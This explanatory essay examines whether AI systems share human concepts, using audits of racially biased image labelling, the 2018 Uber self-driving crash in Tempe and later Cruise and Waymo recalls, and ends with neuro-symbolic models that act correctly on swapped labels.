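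The models in *DataComp* (2023), a project that compares ways of selecting training data for image-text models, did much better on animal labels, classifying at most 0.1% of faces in any subgroup as non-human. One of the two tests offered labels that combined race and gender, so most faces had a human label that described them closely. This is much easier than choosing between "human being" and a list of insults. But the models' errors in classifying gender differed widely between groups. On FairFace, a collection of faces balanced by race, models trained on filtered data labelled 20.7% of Black men, 19.3% of East Asian men and 17% of Southeast Asian men as female.

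*Uncovering Bias in Foundation Models* (2025), a more recent audit, shows that crime labels are still a problem for CLIP. The share of FairFace photographs that the model labelled "criminal" ranged from 2.4% to 29.4% across seven groups, and the share labelled "thief" ranged from 1.2% to 29.3%. For "fraudster", the range was 34.8% to 83.0%, which suggests that the model applies this word far too readily to faces in general, as well as unevenly. On IdenProf, a collection of pictures of people in different occupations, the rate for "criminal" was at most 6.0% in each of ten groups. A uniform or a workplace may give the model better evidence for some other description, so figures from close-up faces may not apply to ordinary photographs.

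### A misplaced boundary, a missing cost or a different concept

At least three different kinds of classifier could have labelled Alciné's photographs "Gorillas". The first might distinguish people from apes by the shape of the face and body, much as we do, but fail when a picture is too dark to show them. Brightening the picture would correct the error. The second might give "gorilla" a probability of 0.51 and "person" 0.49, and display the insulting label only because nobody had set a higher threshold. We could see this in its scores. The third might rely mainly on colour. It would be confident in the wrong label even in good light, and it would probably label an albino gorilla a person. Only the third would support the claim that Google's software had a very different concept of a gorilla, and we can't tell from the label alone which of them Google had.

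Zunger's point about history raises the harder question of whether caution about using a word is part of the concept. Someone at a zoo who sees a dim figure behind a fence may think it is probably a gorilla, but will hesitate to say so if it might be a Black visitor. If a concept includes everything that determines when someone applies a word, then this caution is part of the human concept, and Google's classifier lacked it. But then the block gave Photos an even stranger concept of a gorilla, one that applies to no gorillas. It seems better to treat the caution as knowledge about people and insults, since a small child who has never heard the slur can still know what a gorilla is.

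The word "primates" complicates this case because people are primates. Zoologically, Facebook's label was true of both the men in the video and the police officers. The mistake was the software's inference that someone who had watched the video would want more videos about primates. People do not infer that from seeing other people. Because a concept includes what follows from a label, this is closer to a difference of concepts than a wrong name on a photograph would be. To establish such a difference, Facebook would have to show that its software applied "primates" because of the men in the video, and whether it did the same for videos of white people.

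In WIRED's 2018 test of Google Photos, a search for "black man" returned black-and-white photographs of men. The results alone show that the app applied "black" to the colour of the picture, while a person typing those words would almost certainly have used it to describe the man.

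## The Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a self-driving Uber test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, 49, as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Rane and colleagues give the crash as an example of a machine that used a human word without the human concept. Google and Facebook published little about their labelling errors, but investigators reconstructed this crash almost to the tenth of a second. The fullest account is *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the United States agency that investigates transport accidents. Uber gave the NTSB the data that the car had recorded.

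### The car and the road

The car was a 2017 Volvo XC90 to which Uber had added its own sensors and driving software. The sensors were cameras, radar and lidar, which measures distance by timing the reflections of laser pulses. On routes Uber had mapped, the software did all the steering, accelerating and braking. An employee in the driver's seat, the operator, was supposed to watch the road and take over in an emergency.

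Uber's test cars had driven this route about 50,000 times. Their record gave little warning of the fatal crash. In the 18 months before it, the cars had 37 crashes and minor incidents while driving themselves. In 33 of these, another vehicle hit the test car. In one of the others, a test car hit a bent post that stuck out into its lane from a bicycle lane.

The car was heading north at about 44 mph in the right lane of two through lanes. Herzberg was walking from the median, on the car's left, towards the right-hand side of the road. The nearest crosswalk was 380 feet further on. The road was dry, and there were working street lights nearby.

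### The last 5.6 seconds

The software could classify a moving object as a vehicle, pedestrian or bicycle, or as "other" if it could not determine the class. The table follows the NTSB's timeline.

| Seconds before impact | Class | Predicted path | Car's response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Standing still | None |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Standing still | None |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the left lane, next to the car's | None |
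| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches several times between vehicle and other | Switches between standing still and moving along the left lane | None |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Standing still | None |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane | None |
| 1.5 | Other | Standing still, partly in the car's lane | Plans to steer around her |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | Detects an emergency and holds back braking for one second |
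| 0.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | Sounds an alarm and plans to slow down gradually |

The operator took hold of the steering wheel 0.02 seconds before the car hit Herzberg at 39 mph, and braked 0.7 seconds after. The car had already slowed by a few miles per hour, but only because its route included a right turn at the next junction. It did not respond to Herzberg until 1.5 seconds before impact.

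The system then planned to pass her on the right. This would have been sensible for an object standing still at the left edge of the lane, but Herzberg was walking to the right, so the plan would have taken the car towards where she was about to be. Within 0.3 seconds, she had moved far enough to make the plan impossible.

### Goals and lost history

The software predicted an object's path from two main ingredients. The first was a typical goal for its class. A vehicle in a traffic lane would usually have the goal of carrying on along that lane, for example, and so would a bicycle. The second was the object's tracking history, the series of positions at which the sensors had already detected it. In simplified form,

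predicted path at time t = F(goal of class c, positions from time s to time t),

where c is the object's current class and s is the time at which the software last changed that class.

Each time the class changed, the software reset s to t. It stopped using the earlier positions and treated Herzberg as something that had just appeared. Immediately after a change, it had only one position, which gives no speed or direction, so it could rely only on the goal.

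The software assigned no goal to objects in the "other" class because it had not identified them. It treated them as stationary and ignored them unless they were directly in the car's path. It also assigned no explicit goal to pedestrians away from a crosswalk, but if it kept classifying them as pedestrians, it might still predict from their speed and direction that they would cross.

The NTSB's measurements of the road allow a rough check of how much the lost history mattered. When the radar first detected Herzberg, she was about 10 feet from the left through lane. She had just entered it 1.7 seconds later, so she was walking at nearly 6 feet per second, a brisk pace. At that speed, in the 3.9 seconds left before the impact, she would cross the 13.6-foot lane and get about 9 feet into the next one, which would put her in front of the car. A program that projected her path at that speed could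 have predicted the collision while the car was still 243 feet away. The car could then have stopped in time with well under half of the braking that the software was allowed to use.

Keeping the history might not have been enough, though. The class stayed at "bicycle" from 2.6 to 1.5 seconds before impact, and Herzberg walked about 6 feet sideways in that time. Yet from 2.5 seconds onwards the software kept predicting that the bicycle would travel along the left lane. The goal seems to have counted for more than the movement here, but the NTSB notes that the predictions also depended on many other factors, so we can't tell exactly how the software combined goal and history.

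Even the last prediction may have been right for the wrong reason. The software had just reclassified her again 1.2 seconds before impact, so it had no history to use. It predicted that a bicycle in the car's lane would be in the car's way, and it would have predicted the same for a cyclist riding ahead of the car in the same direction.

### What Uber changed

After the crash, Uber revised the software to keep an object's earlier positions even when its class changed. It also added crossing the road away from a crosswalk to a pedestrian's possible goals.

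Uber then ran the sensor data from the crash through a September 2018 version of the software. NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, a technical file from the same investigation, gives Uber's account of the result. The new version classified Herzberg as a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original moment of impact and predicted that she would cross into the car's path. It started to brake more than four seconds before that moment, early enough to prevent the crash.

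This result is encouraging, but it doesn't show that the new treatment of history would have saved her. Uber ran the simulation itself, and the September version included other changes. That version also labeled her correctly early on. With a steady "pedestrian" label, the old software might have predicted the crossing too, because it could use a pedestrian's speed and direction when the class did not change. To test the history rule separately, Uber would have had to give the new version the old sequence of wrong labels and check the path it predicted.

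### Two popular summaries of the crash

One common summary is that the car could not deal with jaywalkers. Smart Cities Dive, a trade publication, reported that the car did not stop because "it wasn't programed to react to jaywalkers". This goes back to a sentence in the NTSB's technical file, which says that the software never classified Herzberg as a pedestrian because she was crossing where there was no crosswalk, and that the design "did not include a consideration for jaywalking pedestrians".

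Taken literally, that sentence means that the software failed to recognise a person because there was no crosswalk, but the wrong label and the missing goal were probably separate faults. According to the investigators' own description of the design, the software could classify someone away from a crosswalk as a pedestrian and lacked only a ready-made goal for them. Elsewhere in its final report, the NTSB attributes the wrong labels to the general difficulty of identifying objects. If the literal reading were correct, distance from a crosswalk would be a background cue for "pedestrian", much as snow was for "wolf". Uber could have tested that reading by replaying the sensor data with a crosswalk added to the map and checking whether the label changed to "pedestrian".

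The summary also exaggerates the software's limitations. Operators told investigators that they routinely came across jaywalking pedestrians while the cars were driving themselves, though the NTSB doesn't report how often the software handled these encounters and how often the operator had to step in.

Nobody has published an explanation of why the software kept mislabelling Herzberg. The bicycle is a plausible cause. She was pushing it on the side away from the approaching car, but it was much longer than her body seen from the side, so parts of it would still have shown in front of and behind her. Darkness is less likely, because nearly all the labels in the timeline came from the lidar, which supplies its own light. Distance may have contributed at first, when she was about 100 metres away and near the limit of the lidar's stated range, but the label was still wrong when she was just over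 20 metres away.

The other summary is the claim by Rane and colleagues that the car lacked the concept of crossing a street without a crosswalk. They then list "pedestrian" with "wolf" as words that machines share with us but understand differently. However, the car never applied the label "pedestrian" to the woman it killed. The National Public Radio story they cite, as published by KPBS (2019), a public broadcaster in San Diego, says that the car "did not recognize her as a jaywalking pedestrian". A reader could easily take this to mean that the car recognised a pedestrian but not a jaywalking one. Smart Cities Dive makes a similar slip when it includes "pedestrian" among the labels that the software switched between, just after saying that the software didn't classify her as one.

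Uber's software gave Herzberg wrong labels throughout, unlike the wolf classifier, which gave the right label for the wrong reason. A person watching the same road would therefore have disagreed with the software about the label before any question of concepts arose. The most ordinary description is that the software failed to recognise her.

There was a difference in concepts as well, in what the software inferred from its labels. Most people know that a pedestrian may cross anywhere, and Uber's software did not attach that goal to the class. The NTSB lists this among the reasons why the software failed to predict Herzberg's path, so the first half of what Rane and colleagues say has some support. But the software would have used its expectations about pedestrians only if it had classified her as one. The expectations that it did use belonged to the other classes:

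- It expected a bicycle to ride along the lane. People expect that too, but they give it up when they see the bicycle side-on and moving across the road.
- It expected an unidentified object to stay where it was. A driver who sees an unfamiliar shape moving across the road will expect it to keep moving, whatever it is.

The example would therefore suit the thesis better if the word were "bicycle" or "other". The lidar's wrong labels may have come from something the software had learned, but the goals and the rule for discarding history were part of the design, so neither word is a case of a network picking up a strange idea from its training data. Uber's engineers could read the software's assumptions about bicycles in the design and change them without collecting new photographs, whereas the students in the wolf experiment had to infer the snow rule from examples.

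The rule about history affected every class in the same way, so it is hard to describe as a concept of anything in particular. It resembles a mistake in record-keeping more than a misunderstanding of the word "pedestrian". A driver who takes a shape for a bicycle and then realises it is a person pushing one still remembers where it was a second ago, but the software did not use an object's earlier positions after changing its class.

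Uber knew that people jaywalk, even though it had left jaywalking out of the software's list of goals. Its operator training included a closed course with motorised dummies, where trainees practised looking out for pedestrians both on and off crosswalks.

### The brakes

Even after all these mistakes, the car had 1.2 seconds to brake. It was travelling at 43 mph and was about 22 metres from Herzberg, so stopping in time would have required a deceleration of about 8.4 metres per second squared (m/s²). The car could brake at about 9 m/s² on that road, but Uber had limited the software to 7 m/s².

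When avoiding a collision would take more braking than the limit allowed, the software held back its braking for one second, which the NTSB calls "action suppression". The delay gave the software time to check that the danger was real and to look for another path, and gave the operator time to take over. Uber had introduced it because it worried that false alarms would make the car brake or swerve violently. The software did not alert the operator when the delay began.

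After that second, the software would brake as hard as its limits allowed only if this could still prevent the collision. Otherwise, it sounded an alarm and began to slow the car gradually. It would not brake hard just to reduce the speed of an impact, although a pedestrian is much more likely to survive a slower one.

The software also limited how quickly braking could build up, to 5 m/s² for each second. At that rate, braking took 1.4 seconds to reach its maximum, which was longer than the time left. By a rough calculation from the figures above, if the software had started to brake without the one-second delay but kept to both limits, the car would have hit Herzberg at between 30 and 35 mph instead of 39; if braking could also have built up four times as quickly, as Uber allowed after the crash, the speed would have been in the low 20s.

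Uber made both changes, and the revised software also braked to soften collisions it could not prevent. Uber told investigators that the changes had not led to more false alarms. But by then it was testing at no more than 25 mph on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh, so this is little evidence of how the software would have behaved at 45 mph.

The Volvo also had its own braking system, which could detect pedestrians and cyclists, but it switched off whenever Uber's software was driving. Both companies considered the systems incompatible. Their radars used the same frequencies, and the brakes had no way to prioritize one system's commands if both sent them.

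Volvo later simulated how its system would have responded, using 20 slightly different versions of Herzberg's walk. The system would have warned the driver 2.5 seconds before impact and started braking 1.4 seconds before. In 17 of the 20 versions, the car slowed enough for her to get out of its way, and in the other three it hit her at less than 10 mph. Volvo had an interest in this result, and its simulation assumed the sensors worked perfectly. But a British testing organisation, Thatcham Research, re-created the situation on a closed course with a real car and a dummy pushing a bicycle. The car either avoided the dummy or slowed a great deal before hitting it.

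So Volvo's factory-fitted system might well have prevented Herzberg's death, even though the test car carried far more sensors. By the time Uber resumed testing in December 2018, it had changed the frequency of its radars and worked out with Volvo which system's commands should take priority. Volvo's system then stayed on while Uber's software was driving.

### The operator and the company

The NTSB named the probable cause of the crash as the operator's failure to watch the road and the driving system because her phone was distracting her. It did not name the software as the probable cause. The phone was streaming a television show throughout the trip. While the car was moving, she spent 34% of the time looking down towards the bottom of the centre console, where she had put the phone. She last looked down about 6 seconds before the crash, just before the radar detected Herzberg, and looked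 up again about one second before impact.

ABC15's *Backup driver in self-driving Uber that killed woman pleads guilty* reports that the operator, Rafaela Vasquez, told police that Herzberg "came out of nowhere". Investigators who visited the road at the same time of night found that people could see much better there than video from the car suggests. The video seems to support Vasquez because Herzberg becomes visible in it only about two seconds before the impact. In a police test, from 637 feet away, an officer driving the same car could see a colleague in dark clothes holding a bicycle at the edge of the turning lane.

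The NTSB estimated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to notice Herzberg and respond. The lower figure allows for the car coming out of a bend, where drivers don't usually look beyond their own lane. Even two seconds would probably have been enough to avoid the crash or make it less severe.

It would be too simple to put everything down to one careless employee. People are poor at watching a machine that seldom fails, and the better the machine works, the less closely they watch it. Researchers have found this tendency, known as automation complacency, among air traffic controllers and in aviation crashes. Uber's design relied on the operator to notice the very situations that the software could not handle, and several of the company's decisions made that less likely:

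- Uber had originally put two people in each car. In autumn 2017, it reduced this to one, who had to watch the road and also record unusual events on a tablet.
- A camera in the car filmed the operator, but supervisors rarely looked at the recordings. Between April 2017 and February 2018, Uber identified 18 operators who had broken its rule against using phones. Investigators found no sign that anyone had checked Vasquez's recordings before the crash.
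- The self-driving group had more than 1,000 employees but no safety division. Its head of operations, who had no experience in safety management, also served as its safety manager.

The NTSB counted Uber's poor oversight of operators, poor risk assessment and lack of protection against complacency as contributing causes, and attributed all three to the company's inadequate safety culture. It also named Arizona's weak supervision of self-driving tests and Herzberg's decision to cross outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs. Blood tests had found a high level of methamphetamine. Arizona law required her to yield to the car, but it also required drivers to take care not to hit pedestrians anywhere on the road.

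A difference in concepts therefore explains only part of the crash. An attentive operator would probably have prevented the crash or made it less severe, even if the software had still labelled Herzberg a bicycle, and Volvo's own braking system might have done the same. Better predictions would probably have prevented it too, even with an inattentive operator. The software's expectations about bicycles and unidentified objects were a necessary cause, but Uber had also removed or weakened most of the car's other protections.

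When Uber resumed testing, it again put two people in each car. A new camera system sounded a chime and notified a supervisor if the person in the driver's seat looked away from the road for several seconds.

The criminal case against Vasquez lasted much longer than the investigation. Prosecutors charged her with negligent homicide in 2020, according to a Reuters report by Shepardson. Newsday's *The backup driver in the 1st death by a fully autonomous car* (2023) reports that she pleaded guilty on 28 July 2023 to the lesser charge of endangerment, and a judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation. Under her agreement with prosecutors, the offence would become a misdemeanour if she completed probation.

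## Towed trucks, articulated buses and school buses in later driving systems

Uber's software never labelled Elaine Herzberg a pedestrian, so the Tempe crash shows little about how a driving system predicts the behaviour of something it has recognised. Later failures of driverless taxis are more informative, because in several of them the car identified the object correctly but then acted wrongly. Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, and Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, ran these taxis.

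Much of the evidence comes from recall reports, which companies file with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator. A recall of driverless taxis usually means the company updates the software on its own cars, often before it files the report. The company also writes the explanation of the fault and has an interest in making the fault look unusual.

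### Three kinds of fault

Driving software labels the things around the car, predicts how they will move, and then chooses what the car should do. It can go wrong at each step:

- *Wrong label*: the software takes a thing or an event for something else, as Uber's software took Herzberg for a bicycle.
- *Wrong prediction*: the label is right, but the software expects the thing to move in a way that it doesn't.
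- *Missing rule*: the label and the prediction are right, but the software has no rule for what the situation requires, such as waiting for a school bus that is letting children off.

Someone with access to the software could tell whether a wrong label or another step caused the failure by correcting one step at a time and replaying the event. If the car behaves properly once it has the right label, the wrong label caused the failure. Outsiders usually have to infer the cause from the company's description.

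A wrong label may only mean that the software didn't detect an object clearly. Wrong predictions and missing rules concern what the software infers from a label, so they are more direct evidence of whether people and machines share a concept. Good driving doesn't prove that the labels are right, since a model that confuses pedestrians with red lights will stop for both.

### An articulated bus in San Francisco

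On 23 March 2023, an articulated city bus, which has two sections connected by a flexible joint, pulled out of a stop in front of a driverless Cruise car. According to Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023), the software detected both sections. As the bus moved into the car's lane, its rear section hid the front one, and then the bus slowed. The software calculated that the hidden front was still moving forward and that the rear would follow it, so the car braked too late. It hit the bus at 10 mph, according to The Drive's *Cruise recalls all of its autonomous cars after bus crash*, but nobody was hurt.

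Cruise's software distinguished the two sections of the articulated bus and predicted that the rear would follow the front, as it does on every articulated bus. But it mistakenly relied on an estimate of the front section, which was out of view, instead of the movement of the rear section, which was visibly slowing down. Treating the bus as a single rigid object would probably have prevented the crash, because when one end of a rigid object slows, so does the other.

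Cruise's software seems to have labelled the bus correctly but made a wrong prediction about it. It kept using an out-of-date estimate, which is nearly the opposite of the problem with Uber's software, which discarded earlier observations too soon.

Cruise updated all its cars two days later. A software release on 12 January had introduced the fault, so the cars had been driving with it for ten weeks. In its report, which covers 300 copies of the software, Cruise wrote that the update would prevent a recurrence but didn't describe the change. It had found no other collision with this cause when it filed the report. Cruise stopped all driverless operations seven months after the update, following a much worse crash, so there was little time to see whether the repair worked.

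### A pickup truck under tow in Phoenix

Waymo's first recall came after two of its cars hit the same towed pickup on 11 December 2023. Waymo's *Voluntary recall of our previous software* (2024) describes a tow truck pulling the backwards-facing pickup, which stayed at an angle across a traffic lane and a centre turn lane. The tow truck kept going after the first collision, and the second Waymo car hit the pickup a few minutes later. Neither car had a passenger, and nobody was injured.

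Waymo says a "persistent orientation mismatch" between the two trucks led its software to predict the pickup's movement incorrectly, but doesn't say which assumption failed. Perhaps the software assumed that a vehicle moves along its own length, in either direction. An ordinary truck at an angle soon leaves the lane or straightens up, but the pickup stayed at the same angle and kept moving down the road. A simpler assumption, that a truck travels the way it faces, fits less well. The pickup was facing backwards, so the software would have predicted that it was coming roughly towards the Waymo car, and the car should have braked.

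A person who notices the tow truck will expect the pickup to go wherever the tow truck goes, so the case is fairly good evidence of a difference in concepts, though a narrow one. Waymo's description is consistent with a wrong prediction, but the company doesn't say whether its software recognised that the pickup was being towed. If the software had labelled the trucks as two separate vehicles, an incomplete label would have caused the wrong prediction.

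The second collision is weak evidence of how common the problem was, because both cars met the same truck. But it shows how a fleet differs from a group of human drivers. When one driver misjudges an odd vehicle, the next may well get it right, whereas cars with the same software are likely to repeat the mistake until the company updates them.

Waymo began installing a fix nine days later and finished on 12 January 2024. The recall covered up to 444 vehicles, according to KRTV's *Waymo issues recall after two self driving cars hit the same truck*. Waymo's account gives no figures for how its cars handled towed vehicles before or after the update, so it doesn't show how well the fix worked.

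### A pedestrian dragged under a car

The crash that stopped Cruise's driverless fleet happened in San Francisco on the night of 2 October 2023. A woman crossing against the signal had passed in front of a Cruise car and reached the next lane when a human-driven Nissan hit her and threw her into the Cruise car's path. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) gives a timeline assembled from reports by two firms Cruise had hired, the engineering consultancy Exponent and the law firm Quinn Emanuel.

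| Seconds from the car's impact | Event | Cruise software |
|---|---|---|
| −7.9 | The woman enters the crosswalk | Predicts that she will be out of the way in time and keeps accelerating |
| −5.3 | She leaves the car's lane | Has raised the speed from about 5.5 to 13.5 mph |
| −4.8 | She and the Nissan are on paths that could meet | Predicts both paths but doesn't consider that the two could collide |
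| −2.9 | The Nissan hits her | Keeps its speed |
| −2.0 | She is still next to the car's lane | Stops tracking her reliably |
| −0.78 | She enters the car's lane, about 21.5 feet ahead | Doesn't brake |
| −0.25 | She is directly ahead | Orders braking for something it can't identify |
| 0 | The car hits her at 18.6 mph, then a front wheel runs over her | Records a side impact |
| 1.8 | The car stops | Starts to pull over a twentieth of a second later |
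| 8.8 | The car stops again after dragging her about 20 feet | Has cut the manoeuvre short because a wheel was slipping |

After a collision, Cruise's software chose between staying still and pulling out of traffic. In its recall filing on the crash, also titled *Equipment Recall Report* (2023), Cruise says the choice depended on who was involved, where the impact was and how severe it seemed. The software classified this frontal impact as a side impact and chose to pull over. The car's own body had partly blocked its lidar's view of the woman, which contributed to the mistake. In a later summary of Exponent's findings, Cruise adds that a map error contributed, because the software failed to recognise that the car was already in the outermost lane.

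The wrong label here was for an event rather than an object. The right label would have kept the car still, but the rule attached to the wrong label also differed from the one a person would follow. A driver who had hit someone with the side of the car would stop and look. Exponent judged that an attentive driver would have noticed some kind of impact and would not have driven on without investigating. The Cruise car drove on almost at once, although one of its cameras showed the woman's legs throughout.

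The car made a different error before either collision. California law requires drivers to slow down when approaching a pedestrian in a crosswalk, but the car sped up by 8 mph while the woman was crossing its lane. The software had labelled her correctly and correctly predicted that she would get out of the way. It may therefore have lacked a rule to slow down, though Koopman doesn't report whether the rule was missing or something else took priority over it.

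Cruise maintains that its car "unavoidably struck her". Koopman disagrees, citing Exponent's calculation that the car would have missed her if it had started to brake as soon as she entered its lane. Both claims are reasonable by different standards, since few people could have reacted in 0.78 seconds but a computer could have. The software could also have become cautious much earlier if it had allowed for a collision between two other road users.

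Cruise said its updated software would have kept the car still after the impact. The company installed the update on its supervised test cars and promised to install it on the driverless ones before they returned to the road. It had already paused its driverless fleet, two days after California suspended its permits, so the recall filing includes no data from driverless driving to show whether the update worked.

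California's complaint was partly that Cruise had failed to disclose the dragging. Quinn Emanuel's report, which Cruise (2024) filed with a state regulator, found that more than 100 employees knew about it before the company's first meetings with officials. Nobody at those meetings pointed it out. Cruise's staff relied on a video, but connection problems probably kept some of the officials from seeing it properly. The law firm did not find that Cruise's staff had set out to deceive anyone, but the episode is a reason to read companies' accounts of their own failures carefully.

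### School buses in Atlanta and Austin

American school buses flash red lights and extend a stop arm while children get on or off, and other drivers must generally stop and wait. NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) describes an incident in Atlanta on 22 September 2025. A Waymo car approached the right side of a stopped bus from a side street and stopped. It then drove around the front of the bus, close to the children getting off, and past the stop arm on the other side.

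NHTSA opened an investigation the next month. According to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*, the Austin school district in Texas documented 19 violations by Waymo cars, and Atlanta's public schools recorded six. In one Austin case, the car stopped briefly, then drove on while a student was crossing the street.

According to Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), the cars were slowing or stopping for school buses, but the software also included features that kept them from getting in the way of certain "priority vehicles", such as public buses and school buses. A release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the software predicted what other road users intended to do. As a result, a car waiting for a school bus would sometimes calculate that it was holding the bus up, and drive on to get out of its way.

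If Waymo is right, the system labeled the bus correctly but wrongly predicted that it was trying to leave, when it was loading children. This prediction led to a violation only because making way for the bus took priority over waiting for it. The update reversed that order. Video of the cars alone could not have shown whether the rule to wait was overridden or missing.

Waymo updated all 3,067 affected cars between 5 and 17 November 2025 and filed the recall in December. It knew of 12 traffic citations and no collisions connected with the fault. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports that the company considered its fixes sufficient and declined a request from Texas authorities to suspend service in school districts.

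The violations continued. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives a preliminary account of one in Austin on 12 January 2026. An empty Waymo car stopped for a school bus with its red lights flashing and stop arms out. The car then sent a question to a remote assistance worker in Michigan: "is this a school bus with active signals?" The worker answered "No", and the car drove past the bus.

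The immediate fault this time was a wrong label supplied by a person. The worker presumably knew what a school bus was, and may have missed the lights or been unable to see them well. The NTSB has not explained the worker's answer. It would be odd to conclude from this mistake that the worker had a different concept of a school bus, and we should be just as slow to conclude that about software that makes the same mistake.

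The NTSB later added a 25 March incident to its investigation, according to Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving Waymo vehicle illegally passing Austin school bus*. The agency has not yet determined a probable cause. When the investigation opened in January, Koopman estimated in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents* that the final report would take 12 to 24 months.

In November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query, a review of whether an earlier repair was adequate, into 2,895 Waymo vehicles. The Straits Times reports that most of the incidents NHTSA had identified happened after Waymo said the repair was complete. The update therefore didn't end the problem, though it may have reduced it. The faulty release was in wide use for about two months, while the period after the repair was nearly a year, so most of the incidents could have happened after the repair even if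 they had become much less frequent. NHTSA has yet to establish whether the later incidents came from the original fault, wrong answers by remote workers or something else.

Waymo replies that it has received no citations since March 2026. That is encouraging, but schools were closed for part of that time, and a car can pass a bus without being cited. For example, the first event that Waymo attributes to the original fault didn't lead to a citation.

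### Flooded lanes and closed roads

Two other Waymo recalls from 2026 help show what a missing rule would look like. One of them, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), covers a defect in which a car on a faster road might slow down but not stop after detecting a lane that could be too flooded to cross. Because the software detected the hazard but responded too weakly, this is closer to a missing rule than the school bus case is, though Waymo might have had a rule for stopping and set its threshold too high.

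The other recall concerns cars that could enter closed construction zones on freeways and keep driving at speed. NHTSA says the planned remedy is software to detect when a car is in such a zone and to keep cars from entering one. This suggests the cars sometimes failed to recognise the zones, which would be a wrong label, but they could also have lacked a rule for handling them.

### Rare per mile and rare per encounter

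The companies usually reply that such failures are very rare. After the bus crash, Cruise's chief executive, Kyle Vogt, wrote that "fender benders like this rarely happen to our AVs" (Claims Journal, 2023). Waymo's chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, said that none of the school bus incidents had involved a collision and that he was confident his company's cars were safer around school buses than human drivers (Claims Journal, *Waymo Probed by US Safety Agency Over Austin School Bus Mishaps*, 2026).

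| Figure | Date | Who gave it |
|---|---|---|
| Over 10 million driverless miles | February 2024 | Waymo |
| Over 100 million miles by July 2025, with about two million more each week | October 2025 | NHTSA |
| Twelve times fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians than human drivers | December 2025 | Waymo |
| One collision with a risk of serious injury every 10 to 100 million miles, from the fault in the dragging case | October 2023 | Cruise |

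The comparison with human drivers is Waymo's own calculation, from a company statement quoted in Bloomberg Government's *Waymo Plans Software Recall to Address Bus Incidents* (2025). If it is accurate, pedestrians are much safer overall around Waymo's cars than around human-driven ones. But an injury count leaves out a car that drives past a school bus's stop arm without hitting anyone, so a company can have an excellent crash record and still have a repeated problem at school buses.

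Rates per mile can also sound more reassuring than they should. In October 2025, Waymo's vehicles were driving two million miles a week. At that pace, a failure that occurred once every 10 million miles would happen every five weeks, and one that occurred once every 100 million miles would happen about once a year.

To find out whether a car handles an unusual object as a person would, we need to separate two quantities:

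failures per mile = encounters per mile × share of encounters that go wrong.

Waymo's cars had driven roughly 10 million miles when the company reported the two collisions with the towed pickup. The rate per mile was tiny mostly because cars seldom encounter a truck towed at such an angle. Waymo hasn't reported that any of its cars encountered that truck and avoided it. Miles driven, like the ordinary test photographs of cows and camels, include too few odd cases to be a good test.

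The same problem affects the school bus figures. The 12 citations in the recall report fell between 25 September and 14 November 2025, when Waymo's cars would have driven about 14 million miles at the pace NHTSA gave. That is about one citation every 1.2 million miles, but nearly all of those miles involved no stopped school bus. Before deciding on the recall, Waymo reviewed how often human drivers pass school buses illegally, but the report doesn't include the rates. Human drivers also do this. In the January incident in Austin, five other vehicles passed the same bus, four of them before the Waymo car.

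A fair comparison would use the share of stopped school buses that each kind of driver passes. NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025) asked Waymo how many times each of its cars had encountered a stopped school bus. The public summary of the November 2026 query doesn't even give the total number of incidents, which NHTSA marked as confidential, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026).

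## Models that act correctly with their concepts swapped

A model that first names what is in a picture and then applies a rule to the names can choose the right action in every possible situation and still get the names wrong. Anyone can compare the names with the picture, so mislabeling is easier to study in these models than in self-driving cars. Outsiders often cannot tell from Cruise and Waymo recall reports which label a car had given to the object in front of it.

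### Naming first, deciding second

A *concept bottleneck model* has two parts. The first is a neural network that takes a picture and gives a probability for each feature on a list chosen by people, such as "black bill" or "bone spur". The second part works out the final answer from those probabilities alone. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (2020) applies this design to identifying bird species and grading arthritis in knee X-rays. A doctor who sees that the network has wrongly detected a bone spur can correct that entry, and the second part will recalculate the grade.

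In most *neuro-symbolic models*, people write the second part themselves, as logical rules. Engineers usually train the system on pictures and final answers only, because labelling every feature in every picture is expensive. For a driving task, they supply the right action for each picture. The network has to learn when to output "pedestrian" from whether the rule then produces that action. DeepProbLog, a well-known system of this kind, in effect calculates

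P(action | picture) = Σ P(features | picture),

where the sum runs over every combination of features for which the rule gives that action. Training raises this probability for the right action. A combination of features that isn't in the picture counts as much as the true one, provided it leads to the same action.

Researchers in this field call the features "concepts", but they are really labels, since they are words that the network outputs.

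### Pedestrians and red lights

Suppose the rule is "stop if there is a pedestrian or a red light, and otherwise go". A network has learned to output "red light" for pedestrians and "pedestrian" for red lights. Someone then reuses the network in an ambulance with the emergency rule "ignore red lights, stop for pedestrians".

| On the road | Network's labels | Action under the ordinary rule | Right action in an emergency | Network's action in an emergency |
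|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | Neither | Go | Go | Go |
| Pedestrian only | Red light only | Stop | Stop | Go |
| Red light only | Pedestrian only | Stop | Go | Stop |
| Both | Both | Stop | Stop | Stop |

Under the ordinary rule, the action is right in all four rows, although both labels are wrong in two of them. Under the emergency rule, the ambulance drives at pedestrians and stops at red lights when no pedestrians are present. *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal* (Marconato, Vergari and colleagues, 2023) gives this example.

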